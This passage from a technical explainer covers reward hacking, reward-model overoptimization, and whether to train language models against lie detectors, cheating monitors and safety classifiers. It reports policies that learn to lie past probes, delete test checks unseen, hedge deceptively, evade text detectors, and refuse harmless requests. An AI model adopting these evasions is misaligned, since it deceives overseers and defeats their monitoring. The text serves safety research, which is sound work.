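A ceiling calculated from starting accuracy holds only if accuracy doesn't fall during training. A policy that collapses into writing only "Solution" never answers correctly, so its gap can reach 100 points.

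Zhou's other advance measure is a risk score, $m(1-a)$, the share of the starting policy's outputs that are wrong but pass. This is the policy's exposure per output, summed over all flaws. The score correctly ranked Zhou's settings by how much the judge's scores would inflate, but it doesn't predict the size of the inflation.

### Why training departs from the filter

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses monitors that make errors at random, and its theory predicts better outcomes than the filter does. As long as such a monitor passes right answers more often than wrong ones, its errors only slow learning, and wrong answers eventually disappear. If it passes wrong answers more often, they replace the right ones. The judge from the first worked example passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so by this standard it would be very safe.

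Random errors are harmless here because a wrong answer still earns less than a right one on average. But a judge that always accepts "{" gives that wrong answer the same reward as a correct answer. The filter describes this case, but real training stops short of the ideal solution and uses the same weights for every prompt.

Gradient steps alone disturb the proportions. For two outputs that both pass on the same prompt, with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, simple gradient training changes the log of their ratio at a rate proportional to

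$$(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V),$$

where $V$ is the pass rate on that prompt. The more common output gains on the rarer one. This helps if the most common passing output is right, and does harm if it is wrong.

Shared weights add an effect from other prompts. Suppose the monitor accepts the same wrong answer on a fraction $u$ of prompts. Each of these prompts makes the answer more likely everywhere, with a force proportional to $1-V$, the amount by which its reward beats the average. Each prompt that rejects it makes it less likely everywhere, with a force proportional to $V$. In the simplest case, the net push is proportional to

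$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V.$$

If the monitor passes half of all outputs, training makes a type of wrong answer more common if it passes on 70% of prompts and less common if it passes on only 10%. Once the overall pass rate reaches 90%, both types become less common. A type of wrong answer can therefore spread early in training and decline later, unless it passes on nearly every prompt.

### An experiment with shared wrong answers

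*Wrong the Same Way*, from November 2026, tests this on a task so small that the experimenters could calculate the probability of every possible output. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing one of 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct string and one wrong string. In some runs every problem had its own wrong string, and in others problems shared a wrong string in groups, the largest being all 64 problems. The verifier's miss rate was the same in every run.

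The experimenters measured the *hack fraction*, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, averaged over problems. It was 0.128 before training, and the filter predicts no change. When each wrong string worked on only one problem, the hack fraction fell to 0.025 and the policy reached 97% accuracy. When one wrong string worked on all 64 problems, the hack fraction ended at 0.160, with 84% accuracy.

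The rise to 0.160 is too small to count as amplification by itself. The ten runs behind that average ended between 0.02 and 0.56, with a median of 0.11, which is below the starting value. The experimenters saw clear amplification when they used a larger learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) or a different training method. The table gives the change in the hack fraction from its starting value.

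| Training method | Each wrong string works on one problem | One wrong string works on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam (a standard optimizer), learning rate 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | −0.103 | +0.663 |
| Plain gradient descent | −0.077 | +0.867 |

The widely accepted string did better than the narrowly accepted ones in every row. Whether training suppressed or amplified a given string depended on the learning rate, and nobody could have determined that by inspecting the verifier. To check whether shared weights were the cause, the experimenters gave each problem its own copy of the transformer. The number of problems that shared a string then made almost no difference.

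A comparison of two repairs shows why this matters to someone with limited time to fix a verifier. The experimenters started from a model that had learned some errors of both kinds. One patch stopped the verifier from accepting the universal string, and the other stopped it from accepting all 64 single-problem strings. Each patch removed the same number of accepted errors, so they would rate equally in a static audit. At a learning rate of 0.001, the policy was 99% accurate after the first patch and 91% after the second. At 0.003, the gap was 38 points, with an uncertainty range of 22 to 55. The verifier's score stayed above 97% in both cases, so a developer who watched only the reward would not have noticed the problem.

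A KL penalty pulled the policy back towards the filter's forecast, but this did not always help. With single-problem strings, a β of 0.3 cancelled the suppression and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%.

The formula $u - V$ is only a rough guide. It assumes that the policy is equally likely to write the wrong answer on every prompt. If the policy writes it mostly where the verifier accepts it, training rarely penalizes it on the other prompts, and so favors the answer as though the verifier accepted it more widely than it does. Other effects of the shared weights were about as large as the one in the formula. The experimenters planted the errors themselves, and nobody has yet measured $u$ for a real language model and its monitor.

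### Inheritance and amplification in language models

Zhang's coding experiments are the best evidence for inheritance in a real model. Wrong programs made up about 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and their share did not grow in a follow-up twice as long. They did not spread even though there was no KL penalty to hold the policy in place and GRPO reinforced only wrong programs in some groups. In roughly an eighth of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was wrong.

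For 11 tasks on which the tests kept rewarding wrong programs, Zhang also sampled the models before training. On 9 of them, the characteristic wrong result made up at least as large a share of the false passes before training as after, so the tests had selected errors the models were already making.

In the arithmetic puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues studied, by contrast, two models ended up cheating in most of their outputs. *Wrong the Same Way* suggests that this cheating spread because rewriting the test file works on every puzzle, whereas each of Zhang's errors was specific to a single task. This is plausible, but the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and fine-tuning data.

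The damage a widespread flaw does depends on what else the policy has to do to trigger it. Egashira and colleagues made one verifier accept any answer containing "Certainly" and another accept any answer containing "python". In the first case, the policy put "Certainly!" before mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off below its normal value. In the second, the policy pretended to run a program and made up the result, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. They predict this difference by comparing the true accuracy of answers that contain the phrase with that of other answers to the same question.

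A lower miss rate did not guarantee less damage. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, and accuracy levelled off. A stricter version that accepted near misses on only one side gave worse results, probably because training then pushed the policy to always overestimate or always underestimate.

Using a perfect verifier once every ten steps was mostly enough to rescue runs that would otherwise have levelled off, but runs heading for collapse needed it every second step. In most of these rescued runs, the policy kept the trigger phrase and learned to combine it with correct work.

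### Best-of-n and the KL formula

Best-of-n applies the same pressure without touching the weights. To see how far it moves the output distribution, rank all possible outputs by score and let $q$ be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws has density $nq^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1, and its divergence from the starting policy is

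$$\int_0^1 nq^{n-1}\log\!\left(nq^{n-1}\right)dq = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. It is accurate when every output has a different score and the same output is unlikely to turn up twice, as with long answers and a graded score.

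The estimated divergence can be far off for a monitor that only passes or fails outputs. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a policy with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, where the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. In the example with a 45% pass rate, the limit is log(1/0.45), or 0.80 nats, however many outputs the developer draws. Sixteen draws nearly reach that limit, since the chance that all of them fail is about one in 14,000, so further draws add almost no optimization pressure.

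A graded score has no such stopping point. A higher score is nearly always possible, but the outputs that get it may not be any better.

### Overoptimization of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in their place and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's preferences. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

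The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score below zero. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the gold score on this one later recovered. The average over many questions followed a smooth curve.

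With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's gain over the starting policy was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly it later bends down (this β is not the KL penalty's weight). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n is 0.90 at n = 16, peaks at 1.00 when n is about 147, and falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. Most of the benefit comes from the first few draws. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

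Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score began to fall later. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, so the findings about policy size may not generalize.

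A developer who finds the safe divergence with best-of-n can't use it as a limit for reinforcement learning. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning took much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to lower it. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence is unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

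A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off either. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Later versions of the curves

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same hump-shaped curves for DPO and two related methods, even though these methods have no separate proxy to exploit. The researchers trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. Gao and colleagues'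 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

Runs with a loose KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest was more resistant, so policy size mattered more here than it had in 2022. The training loss didn't help find the peak, because it had little relation to summary quality.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by the fact that very different policies can fit the preference data equally well. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest if the policy splits its outputs evenly between A and B, but it is equally low if the policy always writes C, which nobody has rated.

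In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. In their model, gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats. The expected gain in gold score is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

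where $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The square root comes from a familiar fact about normal distributions, that the best of n draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average.

Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the number of comparisons, more optimization can't raise this limit and only adds to the risk of overoptimization. The budget should therefore grow with that logarithm, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats more.

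Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy's best achievable gold score grew almost exactly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled outputs but did not train a policy, so the budget rule is still a conjecture for reinforcement learning.

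### Which kinds of Goodhart's law make the gold score fall

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using four kinds of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. *Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest. The proxy score equals the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and selecting a high proxy score partly selects lucky noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, an output with proxy score $s$ has an expected gold score of

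$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, the ratio is 0.8, and a proxy score of 3 means an expected gold score of 2.4. If the variances are equal, the expected gold score is 1.5. The ratio is always positive, so the expected gold score falls short of the proxy score but keeps rising with it. This noise therefore can't explain a gold score that falls as the proxy score rises.

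The monitor's noise may include rare, very large errors. The highest proxy scores then come mainly from those errors, and the gold score of the selected outputs drifts back towards the average. As long as the errors are independent of quality, it can't drop below the starting average, because for any given error a better output still scores higher. If best-of-n leaves the gold score lower than it was at the start, the monitor must overscore bad outputs more than good ones.

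Gao and colleagues think *extremal* Goodhart causes most of the decline. Optimization pushes the policy toward outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data, where the relation between proxy and gold no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in the training data, but not at ten times the length. The judges that accept "{" or an empty response fail in this way.

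In *causal* Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a proxy may learn to reward length, and padding an answer then raises its score without making it more informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warned that their curves might break down for stronger ones. Current models are far more capable, so developers would need new measurements before extrapolating the 2022 curves to them.

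The distinction affects what a repair can achieve. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh outputs at $k$ points during a run. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances are additive, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. The gain comes from $\beta$, which mostly reflects extremal errors. Retraining does not change the losses to ordinary noise.

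### Estimates before training and measurements during it

A developer can make the filter's forecast before training by sampling the starting policy, running the monitor, and having people check the outputs that pass. If about 11% of those outputs are wrong, checking about 420 would estimate the rate to within three percentage points. The forecast must be broken down by prompt, though, and it is weakest on hard prompts, where few outputs pass. In each of Zhang's three groups of models, one task showed no wrong passes before training, but more than half of its rewards then went to wrong programs. The starting models had passed the tests on those tasks in only 1 to 4 of 16 attempts, so the lack of wrong passes was very weak evidence that they would stay rare.

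The same sample shows which wrong answers recur across prompts. A developer can run the monitor on each recurring pattern for every prompt, which gives a rough value of $u$ to compare with the pass rate. Patterns that pass on nearly every prompt should be fixed first.

When scores are graded, a developer can use best-of-n sampling to preview the effects of optimization with little compute. From one large pool of scored outputs, the developer can calculate the expected gold score for every smaller n and see whether the curve turns down. A downturn is a clear warning, but a curve that keeps rising is weaker reassurance, because reinforcement learning can reach outputs that wouldn't appear in any practical number of draws from the starting policy.

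The effect of the learning rate and the point at which the gold score peaks have to be measured on the policy as it trains. Short trial runs at the intended learning rate are therefore more informative than further audits of the monitor. They need a gold score that doesn't share the monitor's weaknesses, and another LLM judge may not provide one. After Zhou's policy had trained on its own verdicts, a 14-billion-parameter judge not used in the training passed 77% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 57%. A panel of three judges from different developers, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, passed 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

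When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer, it still missed 72% of the policy's wrong answers. The miss rate was only 1.2% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's and accepted only an exact match. A judge that solves the problem independently can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so its miss rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. That error rate was about 7% in Zhou's test, and a developer can measure it before training begins.

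## Deciding whether to put the monitor into the reward

Some monitors have to supply the reward because nothing else can grade the task, as with the judges of maths answers. Others, such as lie detectors, safety classifiers and cheating detectors, are optional. A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the detector fires, or keep it out of training and use it only to watch the policy.

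### What a penalty gains and what it costs

When the reward penalizes behaviour that the monitor flags, the policy can earn a high reward either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. The case against including the monitor is that training may teach the policy to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop it, leaving developers without the warning the monitor used to give.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports this outcome for the arithmetic puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues designed. The policy, Qwen3-8B, could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the check that stops it from reusing numbers, or by changing the puzzle. The monitor caught every replaced test and no other kind of cheating. When the researchers penalized what it caught, the policy stopped replacing the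 test but deleted the check in about 26% of its outputs. The monitor flagged none of these, so a developer who relied on it could have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

The same experiment also supports the case for a penalty. When the monitor was left out of the reward, the policy cheated in most of its outputs by replacing the test. Adding the penalty ruined the monitor but reduced the cheating, and a better monitor might have reduced it further. If nearly all misconduct is caught, good behaviour becomes the easiest way to earn reward, and the policy may learn it as a general habit without finding the misconduct that the monitor misses.

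The disagreement is therefore about whether a policy more easily learns good behaviour or misconduct that the monitor misses. The answer depends on the monitor and the training method.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, varied both. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counts as a lie if the background facts contradict it. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

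The experiment used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector, another 5% for the final evaluation and the rest to train the policy. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Depending on its threshold, it caught between about 35% and 99.8% of lies.

The experiment imitates a company with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers don't notice lies and prefer them to the truth. Expensive labellers recognize lies, but the company can afford to consult them only when the detector fires. Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers by giving an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The simulated labeller then preferred a lie with reward $R$ to the truth with probability

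$$\frac{e^{R}}{e^{R}+e^{1}}.$$

This is 73% for an undetected lie. For a detected lie the formula gives 12%, although the paper states 5%.

A reward model was trained on these choices, and the policy was then trained against it with GRPO. The detector never scored the policy's own answers during training, so its verdicts affected the policy only through the labels. The table shows three of the resulting policies, each tested on 100 questions.

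| Training method | Detector's catch rate | Share of the policy's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The policy trained with the 95% detector lied less often than the original model, which lied in 22% of its answers, while the policy trained with the 57% detector lied habitually. The change was abrupt, with GRPO policies lying in more than 85% of their answers once the detector's catch rate fell below about 70% to 75%. The exact threshold is uncertain, because an appendix puts it nearer 60%.

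With DPO, which trains directly on the labelled pairs, the share of lies rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed under 25% at realistic catch rates. A DPO policy doesn't generate its own answers during training, so it has little chance to learn which wordings get past the detector. It seems to learn mainly how often labellers prefer lies overall. But the same lack of exploration usually makes DPO less effective than methods like GRPO at improving a model.

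The weight of the KL penalty also mattered. With a catch rate of about 70%, roughly 90% of the answers were undetected lies when the weight was below 0.05, and the share fell towards zero as the weight increased. With a catch rate of about 90%, the weight made much less difference. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, but here it helped determine whether the policy became honest. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of large reasoning models could rely on it, because they now use very small weights.

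### The catch rate at which lying pays

Suppose a policy lies without regard to which lies will pass. If the detector catches a share $t$ of them, the policy's average reward is

$$-t + 2(1-t) = 2 - 3t.$$

Cundy and Gleave use this formula to compare labelling costs, but it also gives a break-even point. Setting it equal to 1, the reward for truth, gives $t = 1/3$, so indiscriminate lying has a higher average reward than truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. At a catch rate of 70%, the average reward for lying is −0.1.

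Yet the GRPO policies lied almost all the time when trained against detectors that caught just under 70% of the lies in the dataset. Their lies had to pass over two thirds of the time to earn more than the truth, so the policies must have been choosing lies that the detector would miss. When Cundy and Gleave ran each policy's answers through the detector used in its training, nearly all of the lies passed.

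The policies optimized the reward model rather than these rewards directly, but that makes little difference. A reward model that couldn't tell detected lies from undetected ones would learn only how often labellers prefer lies on average. It would favour lying when the catch rate is below about 38%, still far from 70%.

It is harder to explain why the policy became honest at a catch rate of 95%, since a lie that passed still earned twice as much as the truth. Part of the reason is probably that the reward model had too few missed lies to learn from. The training set contained 58,500 lies. A 57% detector misses about 25,000 of them, enough for a reward model to learn what they have in common, while a 95% detector misses only about 2,900.

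Cundy and Gleave tested this idea with a stronger reward model, which learned from the actual rewards instead of the labellers' noisy choices. Policies trained with it switched to honesty when the detector caught about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. They doubt that the number of examples explains the whole effect. Still, a more capable model that learns from fewer examples might evade a detector that was good enough in this experiment. They trained policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and saw no clear trend with size.

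The break-even calculation also works for other rewards. If undetected misconduct earns $B$, good behaviour earns $G$ on average and detected misconduct costs $P$, then misconduct pays when

$$t < \frac{B-G}{B+P}.$$

A larger penalty lowers the break-even catch rate. With Cundy and Gleave's other rewards unchanged, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 would lower it from 33% to 8%. But no penalty can deter a kind of misconduct that earns more than good behaviour and that the monitor never catches. Ward and colleagues got similar results with every penalty they tried because the monitor never caught the model deleting the check.

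A developer should therefore measure the catch rate separately for each kind of misconduct. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, the monitor missed two of the three main kinds of cheating every time, but an overall catch rate would not have revealed this. Before reinforcement learning, about 4.7% of outputs were cheats, and 2.0% of outputs replaced the test, which was the kind of cheating the monitor caught, so its overall catch rate was about 43%. On the policy trained without a penalty, which mostly replaced the test, the overall rate would have looked excellent.

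### The budget argument for inclusion

The same arithmetic gives developers a strong economic reason to use a detector. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies and the developer can pay for 18,000 expensive reviews. Random checks would catch 15% of the lies, which is below the break-even point, so training would reward lying. Cundy and Gleave calculate that the developer could instead use 3,000 reviews to find lies for training a detector and the other 15,000 to check the answers it flags. This would catch 80% of the lies, and lying would earn an average reward of −0.4. The benefit lasts only if the policy doesn't learn to tell the lies that the detector misses.

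An option that requires even less work is to skip the reviews and give every flagged answer a reward of −1. In Cundy and Gleave's main setup, with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this would save 48,600 reviews. In a preliminary experiment, it worked about as well as the original method at moderate catch rates, but lying increased again when the catch rate rose above 90%. A detector that sensitive also flags many truthful answers, which are then penalized. These errors may have helped the reward model learn what the detector responds to, which would make the detector easier to evade. Human review of flagged answers keeps truthful answers from being penalized, and may also make the detector harder to evade.

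### Evasion by wording alone

Cundy and Gleave's detector always read the activations of the original model, even when the text came from the trained policy, so the policy could evade it only by changing the wording of its answers. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the policy lowered its score by rearranging its own activations.

In the published samples, some answers now mixed a false claim with a partial admission, and others avoided the question. With a weak KL penalty, the policy hedged nearly every answer in the same way. A reader who saw only the answers might have mistaken this hedging for honesty.

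The evasion was also shallow. At a catch rate of about 80%, an answer had to score above 0.999 to trigger the detector, so a lie could score high and still pass. Many lies from the policy trained with the 57% detector scored just under the threshold, well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, but with more false alarms. It would have been less useful for the DPO policy, whose truthful answers also had raised scores. Developers should keep the full range of scores, because pass-or-fail results don't show these patterns.

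Probes on a frozen model have also served as a reward, with better results. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims. When one probe flagged a doubtful claim, the policy could keep, retract or correct it. Other probes graded the retractions and corrections using the original model's activations. The reward also depended on whether the response was readable and relevant.

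The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, only 10 came from the policy becoming more accurate, while 35 came from inserting corrections into the text while the model was still writing and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The result still supports training against a probe.

### Safety classifiers as rewards

Developers commonly use safety classifiers and judges to train models not to help with harmful requests, and the models often learn to refuse too much. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), Kim, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores text for several kinds of harm. When they trained only on harmful requests, the reward soon reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model refused even harmless requests.

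The classifier correctly rated refusals as safe, but the reward did not measure helpfulness, so even a classifier with a miss rate of zero would not have prevented the problem. Kim and colleagues fixed it by adding harmless requests, including some that only sounded harmful, and rewarding helpful answers to them. At the same willingness to answer harmless questions, the new model resisted attacks better than models trained on fixed examples. A different classifier graded the attack tests, so the improvement was not just a higher score on the Moderation API.

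Some excessive refusal remained. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, reduced it by rewarding the model's reasoning and answer separately. On harmful requests, the model earned reward for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning, up to a limit, and for then giving a safe answer. This model scored 0.930 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless requests, compared with 0.892 for a model rewarded only for safe answers.

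This method makes harmful reasoning routine, so a developer who uses it can't also rely on a monitor that flags harmful reasoning. Kim and Kumar also started the model's reasoning with harmful text and found that its answers were safer than those of the comparison models. They measured safety with the Moderation API, which had also supplied the training reward, so the test is weaker evidence than one with an independent grader.

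A model can evade a narrow rule more directly, by removing the usual sign of misconduct without changing what it is trying to do. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training an agent to refuse malicious requests without using its tools. A rule penalized any output that contained the tag marking a tool call. The model could still attempt the call without the tag, so the developers added a classifier that checked whether the response was really a refusal.

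The best evidence for real improvement comes from OpenAI. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the safety training for GPT-5. One reward model gives a response a safety score $s$, another gives it a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \times s.$$

Some requests for technical details could serve a good or a bad purpose. With invented scores for helpfulness and safety, a bare refusal might receive $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$, a dangerous full answer $1 \times 0 = 0$, and a safe general explanation $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. The reward therefore favors safe, useful answers over bare refusals. Multiplying the scores doesn't protect against the safety model's mistakes, because a dangerous full answer wrongly scored as safe would get the full reward of 1.

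Yuan and colleagues compared this method with training that rewarded refusals, keeping the rest of the setup the same. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The new model's share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower. The gain in safety was small, but the reviewers' scores were not used in training, so they are good evidence that the model had not just learned to score well with its graders. But both models were trained with automated safety grading, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without a monitor in the reward.

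This use of judges continues in current models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety judge that scores responses to harmless, ambiguous and harmful requests in the same training run, so that the policy can't score well by refusing everything.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text let us compare editing finished outputs with training the model that writes them. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) studied 19 paraphrasing tools, most of them sold as a way to avoid detection. They set each detector to a 5% false-alarm rate and tested it on academic writing before and after the tools rewrote it. The catch rate fell from 99.7% to 60.0% for GPTZero, a commercial detector, and from 94.2% to 28.2% for Binoculars, an open-source one. Their own detector, which they had trained on rewritten text, still caught 98.3%.

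Masrour and colleagues, who work for the AI-text detection company Pangram Labs, also fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate rewrites that had fooled their detector. The detector still caught 93.2% of the resulting texts at its normal threshold. This was a fairly mild test because the rewriter, like Cundy and Gleave's DPO policies, learned from a fixed set of examples and received no feedback on which of its own texts passed.

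In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a detector's score as the reward. With up to ten attempts at each of 66 texts, the original model got 1.5% of the texts past the detector as human, and the trained model got 98.5% past. The trained model's rate with a single attempt was 59.1%, so both the training and the extra attempts contributed to the 98.5%. Doubling the KL penalty reduced the ten-attempt rate to 80.3%.

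The trained model evaded the detector by simplifying its language, even though the detector had scored 99% on an ordinary accuracy measure before training. The model's texts averaged 374 words, down from 551, and were easier to read, with a less varied vocabulary and more repeated phrases. A test that only edits finished texts would have missed this change, because editing has to keep most of the original content.

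The evasion worked poorly against other detectors. Two versions of Tommasel and Rodriguez's model placed sixth and seventh in a competition judged by detectors they had not been trained against. A second detector can therefore remain useful after the first has failed, but a developer has to check this, because in Zhou's experiment with maths answers, a judge that had played no part in training also became worse at catching the policy's errors.

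### When to include the monitor

Cundy and Gleave recommend a catch rate above 90% on relevant data, a training method with little exploration, strong regularization towards an honest model, and a separate monitor to check for evasion. The first three conditions can partly make up for one another. Their DPO policies stayed mostly honest with detectors that would have been risky under GRPO, and a strong KL penalty kept a GRPO policy honest at a catch rate of about 70%. A developer who needs extensive exploration and a weak KL penalty should use a much better monitor.

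The 90% figure should apply to each important kind of misconduct, measured on outputs from the policy itself. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 examples of one kind, its true catch rate is probably between about 89% and 98%. That result is enough to rule out the catch rates at which Cundy and Gleave's policies switched to lying, but those rates may be different for other tasks and stronger models. A short trial run on tasks with known answers is a better guide than their threshold.

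The rest of the reward matters as much as the monitor. The policy needs a realistic way to succeed honestly, because a penalty can't teach it to solve problems beyond its ability. It also needs a reward for being useful, or it may learn to refuse. If the monitor is a probe, running it on a frozen copy of the original model prevents the policy from evading it by changing its own activations, but it requires running a second model.

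The decision also depends on what the developer would lose if the monitor stopped working. Penalizing rude or unsafe answers is a reasonable risk when people can recognize the fault by reading the answers. But the monitor may provide the only evidence of deliberate concealment, so the developer should keep it out of the reward unless there is an independent way to detect the concealment.

Developers can use a monitor during training without putting it into the reward. Ward and colleagues added two small sets of parameters to their model, one of which they planned to delete after training. Outputs that the monitor flagged changed only that set, while other outputs changed both. They also trained the set they would keep on separate coding problems where cheating was impossible. After the deletion, the model almost never cheated, even in ways the monitor couldn't detect, and the share of puzzles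 it solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

The policy had no incentive to evade the monitor, because being flagged didn't lower its reward. The method is new, and the largest model trained this way with reinforcement learning in the experiments had 8 billion parameters. The monitor's verdicts still affect the weights, so the developer needs another monitor for an independent check.

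### What to hold out

A low score on a monitor used in training is weak evidence of good behaviour. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) found scores near zero both in runs with little cheating and in runs where the policy cheated almost all the time. Only tests of the policy's behaviour distinguished the two.

The developer should keep at least one monitor out of the rewards, the data filters and the choice of checkpoint, and that monitor should use different evidence from the one in the reward. A monitor that reads the chain of thought is a natural choice because its evidence is hard to replace, although feedback spillover can still damage it even when the reward covers only outputs. The developer should also reserve some tasks where it can prove misconduct without any monitor, such as coding problems with hidden tests.

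People should also read some of the outputs that the monitor did not flag. A small sample can be enough if the misconduct is common. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, the policy cheated in 26% of its outputs and the monitor flagged none of them. At that rate, the chance that 20 random outputs contain no cheating is only about 0.2%. Rare misconduct takes far more reading to find. If 300 random outputs contain no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

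## Checking whether the policy hides its reasoning in text or stops writing it

A chain-of-thought monitor that never influenced training can still fail if the text it reads no longer contains the policy's reasoning. This happened in the spillover experiments, where the policy needed to write very little to cheat. Harder tasks require more reasoning, which the policy may write in a coded form, hide in text that seems to be about something else, or do inside the network without writing anything. The monitor may flag nothing in all of these cases, just as it would if the policy were behaving well, so the developer needs other tests to tell them apart.

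### Four behaviours that share a name

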